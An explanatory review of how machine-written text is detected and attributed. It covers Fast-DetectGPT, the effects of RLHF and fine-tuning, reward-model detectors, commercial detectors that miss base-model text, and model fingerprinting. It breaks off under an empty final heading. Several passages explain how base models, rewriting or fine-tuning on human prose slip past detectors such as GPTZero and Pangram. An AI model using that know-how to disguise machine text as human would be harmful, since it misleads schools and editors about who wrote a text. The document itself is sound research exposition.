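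Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the altered versions with alternative tokens, which made detection about 340 times faster. A language model has to read the text only once to give the probabilities at every position. After "President", for example, it might give "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11, to use the figures in *Glimpse* (2024). The program then draws 10,000 alternatives for each position, always keeping the original text before it. Finally, it compares the original with the alternatives:

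d = ( log p(x) − μ ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of the alternatives. Bao and colleagues found that human texts score about 0 and machine texts about 3.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and at every position the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The alternatives then have an average log-probability of −89.8, with a standard deviation of 5.6. If a writer chooses the most likely token 75 times, the second most likely 20 times and the least likely 5 times, the text has a log-probability of −73.9. That is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so the text scores 2.8. If the writer chooses them 60, 30 and 10 times, the text scores 0.

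If the same model draws and scores the alternatives, −μ is the sum of the model's entropies at each position, so the program can calculate it without sampling. The numerator is then the text's log-likelihood plus that sum. In tests on five older models, likelihood alone had an average AUROC of 0.87, and entropy alone had 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines the two and divides by σ, reached 0.99.

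Text whose token choices match the scoring model's probabilities will score about 0. This includes text sampled from the scoring model itself at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. A machine text can score 3 only if it favours likely tokens more than those probabilities would. Sampling settings and post-training can both have this effect.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured the effect of sampling settings without changing the model's training. They had the base Llama 3.2 3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.95 at temperature 0.5, 0.87 at 0.9 and 0.37 at 1.1, where the outputs were turning into nonsense. The average lengths were similar, so length can't explain the drop. Across all the settings, AUROC fell as entropy rose, with a correlation of −0.94.

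### The Llama-7B experiment

Xu and Zubiaga compared three versions of Llama 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that then went through RLHF with PPO. For instruction following, they used models released by the AlpacaFarm research project. For question answering, they trained their own on StackExchange, a group of websites where people answer one another's questions, often about programming. For each test, they ran Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero on a sample of 100 machine texts and 100 human texts. The table shows the AUROC.

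| Task and detector | Base | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

They conclude that RLHF tends to make text easier to detect because it makes answers longer and more repetitive. The results for instruction following fit this conclusion, but those for question answering don't.

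Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose by 0.23 on instruction following, which is too much to be chance. With 100 texts on each side, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. The fall from 0.91 to 0.84 on question answering is less certain because it is only about two standard errors. The base model was also so easy to detect on that task that the AUROC had little room to rise.

Xu and Zubiaga point out that StackExchange answers often contain code, which GPTZero probably saw little of in training. This could explain why GPTZero did worse than Fast-DetectGPT on question answering, but not why Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell after RLHF.

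### How much could length explain?

When asked which soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in six words: "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The SFT model used 35 words and the RLHF model used 85. On average, SFT roughly tripled answer length on this task, and RLHF increased it further.

Longer texts are easier to detect even if the writer's habits stay the same. In the earlier example, a text of 400 tokens with the same proportions of likely and unlikely words would score 5.7 instead of 2.8, because the gap in log-probability quadruples while σ doubles. The score therefore grows with the square root of the length.

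A rough estimate of how much length could matter assumes that human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the human average stays at 0. Tripling the length of the machine texts would then raise an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, just below the SFT model's 0.80. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.91 would require RLHF answers about 2.5 times as long as the SFT answers. In the cactus example, they were 2.4 times as long.

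Xu and Zubiaga also calculated AUROC separately by answer length. GPTZero did much better on long answers, while Fast-DetectGPT was more stable, so length probably explains more of GPTZero's rise than of Fast-DetectGPT's. But dividing 100 answers into several length groups leaves few in each. GPTZero also needs at least 150 characters, so its result for the base model presumably leaves out the shortest answers.

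### The human texts and the training data

For question answering, both the questions and the human texts came from StackExchange. For instruction following, the human texts came from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions and expert answers, so detectors were comparing the model's advice on subjects such as cacti and soap bubbles with human writing about medical research.

This mismatch can't cause a rise by itself if the human texts are the same for all three models. But it makes the AUROC hard to interpret, because the score may partly reflect the topic. When the topics did match, Bao and colleagues found PubMedQA harder than other material, with Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for ChatGPT at 0.90, compared with 0.99 on both news and stories. A fairer test would have had people answer the same everyday requests as the models.

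The training data are a bigger problem for a claim about human feedback. AlpacaFarm's SFT model was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had itself trained with RLHF. The rise from 0.68 to 0.80 may therefore reflect patterns that the SFT model learned from an RLHF model. The preference judgments in the next stage came from language models imitating human raters. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that exposure to machine-written text may have made the outputs more detectable.

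The StackExchange data, by contrast, contain answers and votes from people. After RLHF on these data, neither detector did meaningfully better than it had on the base model, so the half of the experiment that used real human feedback doesn't show the effect. It isn't strong evidence against the effect either, because Xu and Zubiaga only had the resources for LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The RLHF model's answers were slightly less similar to the human reference answers than the SFT model's were.

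The diversity results don't clearly support the proposed explanation. The share of distinct n-grams fell from 0.42 for the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after RLHF, but this measure tends to fall as texts get longer. The average similarity in meaning between answers was 0.06 for the base model, 0.09 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF. By that measure, the RLHF model's answers were more varied than the SFT model's, though they were easier to detect. Fast-DetectGPT scores each text separately, so similarity between answers can't affect its score directly.

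### Base and chat models in a larger test

*RAID* (2024), a benchmark with about 15,000 human documents, pairs each document with an output from each model. It sets each detector's cut-off so that 5% of the human texts are wrongly flagged as machine-written, then reports the share of machine texts that the detector correctly flags.

| Model | Fast-DetectGPT, base | Fast-DetectGPT, chat | GPTZero, base | GPTZero, chat | Average tokens, base | Average tokens, chat |
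|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 85% | 85% | 44% | 75% | – | – |
| Mistral | 58% | 81% | 29% | 96% | 370 | 288 |
| MPT | 45% | 57% | 25% | 86% | 379 | 219 |

*RAID* found that the chat versions of Mistral and MPT wrote much more predictable texts than the base versions. The chat texts had about half the perplexity of the base texts when measured with the older LLaMA 7B, a difference that a likelihood-based detector should pick up. Length and repetition can't explain why the chat texts were easier to detect, because they were shorter and less repetitive than the base texts.

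Sampling settings may account for part of Fast-DetectGPT's gap between base and chat texts. Half of the Mistral and MPT texts used a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared and makes text much harder to detect. The penalty may have less effect on a chat model with concentrated probabilities. Cohere's models had no repetition penalty setting, and Fast-DetectGPT caught their base and chat texts equally often. GPTZero still did much better on Cohere's chat texts than on its base texts.

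*RAID* compares base models with finished chat models, so it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial detectors mostly classify base-model text as human, but this finding has the same limitation. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested separate post-training variants. Its detector, which uses variation in how surprising the tokens are, identified text with 97.3% accuracy for a base model and 100% for a DPO version. However, the detector was trained on text from every variant, which left little room for accuracy to differ between them.

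Preference training can also make text harder to detect, as DPO did in most of the tests in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025). The effect on detection therefore depends on which texts the preference data favour.

### Reward scores as a detection signal

If RLHF works well enough, a reward model may score a chatbot's answers higher than anything people write, and a high score would then suggest that a machine wrote the text. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested this in *ReMoDetect* with a public 500-million-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

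The untuned reward model distinguished GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.928, better than plain likelihood (0.855) but worse than Fast-DetectGPT (0.961). Its average across stories, news and biomedical answers was 0.790, which implies an average of only about 0.72 on the last two.

Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further in two steps. They started with questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, and treated ChatGPT's answer as the preferred one:

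L = −log σ( r(x, y_machine) − r(x, y_human) ) + λ · D

The first term is the usual reward-model loss. D measures how far the model's scores on its original training examples have moved, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model might learn the quirks of ChatGPT's answers in this collection and do badly on other models' text.

In the other step, Llama 3 70B rephrased half of each human answer. The reward model learned to rank these mixed texts above the human originals and below ChatGPT's answers, using the same kind of loss for each pair. The mixed texts help the model learn the boundary between human and machine writing because they are closer to it. The table shows how each addition improved the detection of GPT-4's texts, averaged over the three kinds of writing.

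| Version of the reward model | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.790 | 17% |
| ChatGPT preferred to people, no penalty | 0.905 | 39% |
| With the penalty | 0.955 | 59% |
| With the mixed texts as well | 0.979 | 77% |

On stories, the AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.988. But the model was trained to score machine text higher, even though no person had judged ChatGPT's answers to be better, so it became a detector trained with a reward model's loss. The 0.988 shows that this is a good way to train a detector. Only the untuned model's results, which are much weaker, test the idea that RLHF leads to text with unusually high rewards.

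Even those results don't isolate RLHF, because Lee and colleagues compared chatbots with people, not with base models. Their trained detector also worked on a version of OLMo 7B that had only been through SFT, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues suggest that SFT data already reflect human preferences. The detector could also have learned to recognize the style of AI assistants in general.

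In their tests, preference training didn't always make text easy for Fast-DetectGPT to detect. The detector's average AUROC was 0.97 for the SFT-only OLMo and 0.81 for Phi-3 medium, a Microsoft model trained with SFT and DPO. The models differ in many other ways, so this isn't evidence that DPO makes text harder to detect.

### Later tests of the reward signal

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tested reward scores on a benchmark with texts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In the three main tests, the untuned OpenAssistant model had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.73, and ReMoDetect had 0.90 to 0.92. Two other reward models scored between 0.45 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Whether a high reward distinguishes machine text, even text from chatbots, therefore depends on the reward model.

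Liu and colleagues proposed a different score, which needs no reward model and no training:

r(y) = log π_instruct(y) − log π_base(y)

The detection score is high when an instruct model gives a text a higher probability than its own base model does. Its formula is based on the expression for the reward in the derivation of DPO. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98, although none of the texts came from those models. The shift that post-training caused in Llama 3.2 must therefore resemble something in the other companies' chatbots.

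The name "reward" overstates what this score measures. The same subtraction works for any two models, with or without preference training, and here it reflects every change between the base and instruct versions. The similarity between chatbots could come from similar human preferences, similar instruction data or training on one another's outputs. Liu and colleagues also found that plain likelihood detected machine text better with an instruct model than with its base, which has the same possible explanations.

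The AUROC depends heavily on the model pair. In the same tests, it was 0.85 to 0.88 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and about 0.75 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Because the score is a sum over tokens, a cut-off chosen for texts of one length may not suit texts of another.

More recent detectors apply preference training to the scoring model. *HLPD* (2025) trains this model to favour human writing over machine-revised versions, whereas an earlier detector, ImBD, trains it to favour machine style. Both aim to catch text that a person wrote and a model then revised. Such text is also harder to classify with the implicit reward. When Liu and colleagues had language models polish the human texts in their benchmark but still counted them as human, the AUROC with Llama 3.2 1B fell to 0.85.

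## Commercial detectors that take base-model text for human

Schools and other institutions increasingly check texts with commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram. These detectors catch most text from ordinary chatbots but classify most text from base models as human. They may therefore be detecting the style of AI assistants rather than machine-generated text in general.

### How a trained detector learns

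Likelihood tests such as Fast-DetectGPT need no labelled examples, but they can mistake human texts that language models saw in training for machine-written ones. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which can look machine-written because it is so predictable to models.

A trained detector can use any difference between the human and machine texts it learns from, not just likelihood. GPTZero originally relied on perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text. Xu and colleagues now describe both GPTZero and Pangram as neural classifiers trained on large collections of labelled text.

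To train Pangram, Emi and Spero gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. They paired each human text in the training set with a "synthetic mirror", a language-model text on the same subject and of about the same length. For a review, the prompt included the star rating, business name and word count. Without this matching, the network might have learned to recognize topics or lengths instead of machine writing. They also removed openings such as "Sure! Here is an essay", which would have made the task too easy.

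Emi and Spero then ran a first version of the detector on the remaining human documents and retrained it on the ones it wrongly flagged, along with their mirrors. The false positive rate on held-out human texts fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

This procedure searches for human texts that the detector misclassifies as machine text, but not for machine texts that it misclassifies as human. It is also unlikely to produce examples of base-model writing, because the mirrors come from models that can follow a request. All eight models in Pangram's main benchmark were post-trained. Emi and Spero report that Pangram detected more than 99.6% of the texts from seven other models it was not trained on, but none of those was a base model either.

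### Two continuations of the same sentence

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues tested both detectors on base-model text. They took 256 human-written and 256 machine-written passages, including news, book and encyclopedia texts, and kept only the first sentence of each. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B continued these sentences, and the detectors scored only the continuations. The table shows the average probability of human authorship that each detector gave to Llama's continuations of the human-written sentences.

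| Detector | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar for Qwen3 and for machine-written opening sentences. A human opening made the continuation look only slightly more human.

These figures are averages of the detectors' scores, not the share of texts that each detector classified as human. GPTZero's 30.3% for the instruct model could come from scores near 100% on three in ten texts and near zero on the rest, or from intermediate scores on most of them. The base model's averages are less ambiguous, because an average of 97% or 99% requires high scores on nearly every text.

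The task, continuing a text, suited the base models, which might be easier to detect if they had to answer a request. The experiment also can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of later training. Xu and Zubiaga tested the stages separately with Llama-7B, and GPTZero's AUROC rose after RLHF on one task and fell on the other.

Companies update their detectors, and GPTZero's *AI Detection* web page warns that test results are only meaningful for a specific version. Even so, *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) found that the newer Pangram 4 still leaves most raw base-model text unflagged. Rewriting can exploit this weakness to disguise text from a chatbot.

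### A smaller gap in an academic detector

Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, found a gap with a detector that combines training and likelihood. SPADE uses an existing language model without changing it, but puts one of two "soft prompts" in front of the text. A soft prompt is a series of 64 vectors that take the place of words. Training adjusts one of them to make machine texts more probable and the other to make human texts more probable. The detection score is

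S(x) = log q(x | c_AI) − log q(x | c_human)

where q is the language model's probability for the text x, and c_AI and c_human are the two soft prompts. A text counts as machine-written if the score is above a chosen cut-off.

Jiang, Schwab and Li trained SPADE on human texts and on texts from nine families of instruct models but no base models. They then tested it on texts from the *RAID* benchmark. The table shows the AUROC.

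| Model family | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.769 | 0.884 |
| Mistral | 0.767 | 0.980 |
| MPT | 0.790 | 0.970 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.944 |

An average of 0.776 is well above chance, so base-model text must share something with the instruct-model text that SPADE was trained on. Scores also vary much less among the three base models than among the instruct models.

Jiang, Schwab and Li suggest that SPADE does worse on base models because it was trained only on instruct models, or because instructions have less influence on what a base model writes. The second reason is specific to SPADE, which measures how well a prompt explains a text, so it wouldn't explain why GPTZero and Pangram have the same problem.

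### Models fine-tuned on human writing

An instruct model can also become hard to detect after further training on human prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three chatbots and writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The prompt described the author's style and included 20 samples of their work. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books.

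| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human excerpts | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbots with samples in the prompt | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author | 3% | 0% |

Giving the chatbots twenty samples of an author's prose did not hide their own style, but training them on the author's books did. The 3% detection rate after fine-tuning represents one of only 30 excerpts, one per author, so the true rate could be above 10%, though that would still be far below 97%.

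The fine-tuned models escaped detection while writing well enough that readers from the creative writing programmes preferred their excerpts to the human ones in most comparisons. The same readers had strongly preferred human writing to excerpts from prompted chatbots. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of typical AI habits, especially clichés.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found a similar effect with much shorter texts. They fine-tuned four chat models from OpenAI and Meta on 800 or 2,000 tweets, then had the original and fine-tuned versions write tweets about controversial topics such as Brexit and abortion. GPTZero classified 82% to 97% of texts correctly when the machine tweets came from the original models. With the fine-tuned models, its accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

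### Traces of post-training or missing examples

One explanation for these results is that detectors respond to traces of post-training, such as overused words and constructions. Base models lack most of these traces, and they are trained to match human text. If a base model matched its corpus perfectly, no detector could distinguish text sampled from it at temperature 1 from the corpus. If this explanation is right, base-model text will remain harder to detect even after a detector has trained on plenty of it.

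Alternatively, detectors may do badly on base-model text because they trained on so little of it. A network learns features that separate its training examples, so if all the machine examples come from assistants, it need not learn any other signs of machine writing. If this explanation is right, adding base-model text to the training data should close most of the gap.

Xu and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their experiment is consistent with both. A detector trained only on assistant text will learn the traces of post-training whether or not base-model text has detectable features of its own. The results for unseen chat models show that assistants resemble one another, but not that base models are hard to recognize.

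Several results show that base-model text has detectable features. *GPT-Sentinel* (2023) notes that a classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a base model, detected GPT-2 text with 90% accuracy. GPT-2's writing was much less convincing than that of current models, but the detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, which was trained on both base and post-trained versions of newer models, was almost as accurate on a base model as on a DPO version. In *RAID*, Fast-DetectGPT, which does not learn from labelled examples, detected Cohere's base and chat texts equally often.

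Dubois and colleagues found that temperature has a strong effect, so some of these features probably come from the sampling settings rather than the model. A detector trained on base-model text generated with one set of sampling settings might therefore fail on text generated with another.

Dawkins and colleagues came closest to measuring the two effects separately. They trained a small classifier on tweets from one model at a time and tested it on tweets from the others. The table shows its accuracy for the fine-tuned models that were hardest and easiest to detect when the classifier was trained on their own text.

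| Machine tweets in training → in the test | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original → original | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Original → fine-tuned | 50.5% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned → fine-tuned | 71.9% | 86.4% |

Fine-tuning reduced detection accuracy by 49 percentage points for GPT-4o and 42 for Llama. Training examples from the exact model being tested restored 21 of those points for GPT-4o and 30 for Llama, so the lack of suitable examples accounted for about 43% and 71% of the loss, respectively. The remaining loss suggests that the fine-tuned models' text really was closer to human writing.

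These proportions may not apply to base models, because all the fine-tuned models had already been through post-training. Tweets also give a detector very little text, and a larger classifier might have recovered more of the loss. But the results make it unlikely that either explanation is enough on its own. A lack of base-model text in their training data probably explains much of the commercial detectors' near-total failure on base models. Post-training also makes text easier to detect for a detector trained on the right examples.

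A more direct test would train the same detector on equal amounts of base and instruct text, with the same topics, lengths and sampling settings. Including the checkpoints after SFT and after DPO would show whether training on preference judgments adds detectable features beyond those from SFT.

Xu and colleagues ask whether post-training necessarily leaves visible traces or whether better training could avoid them. The author-specific models are partial evidence that it could. They wrote about the content specified in the prompt, yet the detectors almost never flagged their text, so a model can follow a request without sounding like a chatbot. But each of these models had a narrow task, and an assistant that answers all kinds of questions may be harder to train this way.

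### What a verdict establishes in a school or a newsroom

An "AI" verdict means that a text resembles the detector's machine examples more than its human ones. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing which features influence a detector's decisions, and warns against treating a verdict as forensic proof of misconduct. It also reports that verdicts on very short texts are unreliable and that technical writing can trigger false alarms because its vocabulary is limited.

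The share of accusations that are wrong depends on the detector's error rates and on how many students use chatbots. In Emi and Spero's 2024 benchmark, GPTZero missed about 10% of machine texts and wrongly flagged about 2% of human ones. If chatbots wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, a detector with these rates would flag 45 of them and 19 of the 950 human-written ones, so about 30% of the flagged essays would be human-written. With the 0.04% false positive rate that Emi and Spero report for Pangram on student writing, the expected number of false accusations would be less than one. The figures for both detectors come from Pangram's developers and apply to older versions, so a school would need results for the current version on writing like its own students'.

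Average error rates can also hide errors that affect one group more than others. Emi and Spero report that an updated version of GPTZero wrongly flagged seven of 91 English essays by non-native speakers (7.7%), while Pangram flagged none. Even Pangram's developers strongly discourage using it as the only evidence of cheating. A teacher could also look at earlier drafts or ask the student to explain the essay.

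A "human" verdict is useful to a school if the realistic alternative is an ordinary chatbot, but much less useful to an editor if the writer may have used a base or fine-tuned model. Suppose the editor initially thinks a text is equally likely to be human or machine-written, and the detector has the error rates Pangram had on the literary excerpts. If the only possible machine is an ordinary chatbot, a "human" verdict lowers the probability of machine authorship from 50% to about 3%. If it is a model fine-tuned on the author's books, the probability falls only to about 49%.

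Newsrooms are more likely than schools to face the second situation, because people running an influence campaign have a reason to fine-tune a model and keep it private. Dawkins and colleagues designed their study around this threat and recommend also examining the accounts that post a text and whether they act together. Editors can't substitute a detector's verdict for checking facts and sources, because knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a story doesn't establish whether it is true.

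## Telling one model's text from another's

A trained classifier can easily identify which of several well-known chatbots wrote a text, because each has characteristic wording and layout. A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of these characteristics, so attribution also interests companies that suspect a competitor of copying their chatbot.

### The classification task

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave several models the same prompts and collected 11,000 texts from each. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text, using 10,000 texts per model, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was a text embedding network with an added output layer, and its input was limited to the first 512 tokens of each text.

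The classifier was right 97.1% of the time for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, compared with 20% for guessing. Sun and colleagues then tested small versions of four open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Accuracy was 96.3% for the instruct models and 87.3% for their base versions, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the accuracy gap between instruct and base models comes from one pair, Llama and Qwen. When the classifier had to choose between two base models, it was right 81.7% of the time for that pair and at least 95.7% of the time for each of the other five. If it confused Llama and Qwen as often in the four-way test, they would account for about 9 of its 13 percentage points of error. For the other five pairs, accuracy averaged 97.4% for base models and 98.6% for instruct models, so post-training had little room to improve it.

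### What survives shuffling and paraphrasing

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Texts given to the classifier | Chatbots | Instruct models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Remaining words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
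| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarized | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Word choice alone identifies most of the instruct models' texts. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy among chatbots and instruct models. The base models mostly shared the same few most common first words, such as "the" and "and".

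Formatting alone also identified instruct models far better than base models, which mostly wrote plain text. But the classifier still reached 91.4% on instruct models prompted to avoid lists, bold type and other formatting.

When Sun and colleagues removed special characters or paraphrased the text, classifiers lost much more accuracy on base models than on instruct models. The results in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) suggest that this is because part of a base model's fingerprint is leftover web page text, which a paraphrase would remove. Suzuki and colleagues trained a classifier on text from six base models and found that the tokens identifying each model included "Tags", "Category", and the rows of X's that websites use to mask phone numbers. These tokens probably reflect how each developer collected and cleaned its web pages. Base models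 still have clear fingerprints, since with a million texts per model the best classifier was right 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing.

The paraphrasing results don't show that attribution would survive deliberate evasion. Each new classifier had trained on thousands of texts paraphrased in the same way as the test texts, but an investigator usually wouldn't know which tool, if any, had rewritten a text.

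### Why less variety can make attribution easier

Chatbots are easy to tell apart by their text, even though post-training makes each model's answers more alike and different chatbots often come up with the same ideas, such as comparing time to a river. A loss of variety makes attribution harder only if the models converge on the same habits.

Suppose two models begin every answer with either "Certainly" or "Here is". Model A writes "Certainly" 60% of the time and model B 40% of the time. The best strategy is to guess A when an answer begins with "Certainly" and B otherwise, which is right 60% of the time. Now suppose post-training raises A's rate to 95% and lowers B's to 5%. Each model has become more repetitive, with the entropy of its choice falling from 0.97 to 0.29 bits, but the same strategy is now right 95% of the time. If post-training had instead raised A's rate to 95% and B's to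 90%, the best strategy would be right only 52.5% of the time.

A text contains many such choices, so weak tendencies add up. If models A and B each made 25 independent choices with the original 60/40 split, guessing the model that most of the choices favor would be right 85% of the time. A classifier can therefore recognize base models even though their writing is varied.

Sun and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, two answers to the same prompt scored 0.66 on average when they came from the same chatbot and 0.50 when they came from different ones. Sun and colleagues didn't report this measure for base models, so we can't tell how much post-training widened the gap.

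### Different prompts and different sampling

The comparison between 96.3% and 87.3% doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the prompts also differed. The instruct models answered chat prompts from the UltraChat collection, while the base models continued passages of web text. A chat prompt leaves the model free to choose an opening phrase and a layout, whereas a good continuation of a web page follows the style the page already has.

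A classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on the task. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier to tell eight model families apart and tested it on different kinds of request. It identified the correct family for 95% of answers that gave advice or made an argument, but for only 36% of those that rewrote a given text. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

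Sun and colleagues also sampled the instruct models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, but sampled the base models at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty. In the example above, greedy decoding would make model A always write "Certainly" and model B always write "Here is", raising accuracy from 60% to 100% without any change to the models.

The real effect is probably much smaller. The chatbots were still easy to identify at their default sampling settings, and a classifier could barely tell Llama's greedy answers from its randomly sampled ones (59.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%). But that test used only the instruct version, and temperature usually changes a base model's text more.

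The results also don't isolate the effect of preference training, because Sun and colleagues had no checkpoints between the base and instruct versions.

### How a fingerprint passes from teacher to student

Sun and colleagues' distillation experiments are easier to interpret, because they did the training themselves. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. The accuracy of a classifier that had to tell the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. (The 96.5% matches neither of their earlier figures for this pair, 98.3% for the base models and 99.9% for the instruct models, so they presumably measured it under other conditions. The drop is too large for this to matter.)

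In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could then tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time, almost as often as Llama's and Gemma's own outputs.

At least in supervised fine-tuning, the source of the answers can matter far more than the base model. Post-training makes models easier to distinguish when developers train on different data, but can make them harder to distinguish when developers train on the same data. This is a good reason to doubt that preference training is the main cause of the differences between instruct models, although the experiments didn't test it directly.

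Text from models trained on identical data still differs slightly. Suzuki and colleagues trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. A classifier identified the right model 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they fine-tuned one base model three times on the same instruction data in different orders, the classifier was right 40% of the time. These traces are much too weak to identify the source of a single text.

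### New subjects and new versions

Most of these tests used texts much like the classifier's training data. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with less familiar material. It covers four versions of each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). The training set contains news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews, all written by the oldest version in each family. The test set adds patents, answers in the style of Stack Exchange, and texts by the three newer versions in each family.

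Ko and colleagues also proposed a method called ATLAS. They adapted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately to predict each family's text, rather than training one network to choose between families. ATLAS attributes a new text to the family whose adapted model predicts it best.

This scoring method also limits the influence of any single token. Suppose the GPT adaptation gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the Claude adaptation 0.1. GPT scores 1 for that token, and Claude scores 0.5, the ratio of the two probabilities. If Claude's probability were 0.0001, its score would fall to 0.0005, so GPT's lead would grow from 0.5 to almost 1. With log-probabilities, the same change would make the lead eleven times as large, and one unusual word could outweigh many ordinary ones.

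| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.56% | 99.72% |
| New subjects | 95.04% | 97.97% |
| New versions | 71.98% | 84.30% |
| New subjects and versions | 65.27% | 74.27% |

New subjects had little effect on ATLAS's accuracy, but new model versions lowered it by 15 percentage points. When both changed, ATLAS assigned about a quarter of the texts to the wrong model family, even though there were only five families.

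A company can change its models' style a great deal from one version to the next, as Freeburg's em dash counts for OpenAI showed. A classifier trained on an older version's text can therefore easily misidentify text from a newer one.

The benchmark is harder than necessary for public chatbots, because an attribution service could retrain whenever a company releases a new version. The service couldn't do this for a model that a company or government keeps private.

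Longer texts don't necessarily solve the problem. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on books by ten language models, averaging 49,000 words. Existing methods performed as much as 70% worse in tests with unseen authors. Attribution across languages is also difficult. Modarres and colleagues' eight-family classifier was right 81% of the time when trained and tested on English, but a version without the language-specific word features was right only 35% of the time when trained on English and tested on Persian.

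### Models from the same family

Identifying the model family that produced a text is usually easier than identifying the exact model. In *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025) found that the 13-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA had similar fingerprints. A detector trained on one model's text easily recognized text from the same family but did poorly on text from an unrelated model.

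Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a text in 59.8% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues' classifier told pairs of Llama models apart with 61% to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were the hardest to tell apart, while pairs from different generations were usually easier. Modarres and colleagues used a simpler classifier and only about 640 training texts per model, compared with Sun and colleagues' 10,000, so a larger study might well separate the Llama models better.

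Modarres and colleagues could also tell three distilled models from their teachers, with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6%. This is consistent with the inheritance of fingerprints, because a student can differ from its teacher in many ways and still resemble it more than it resembles any other model. Finding the teacher therefore requires comparing the student with several candidates.

### Identifying a model's teacher

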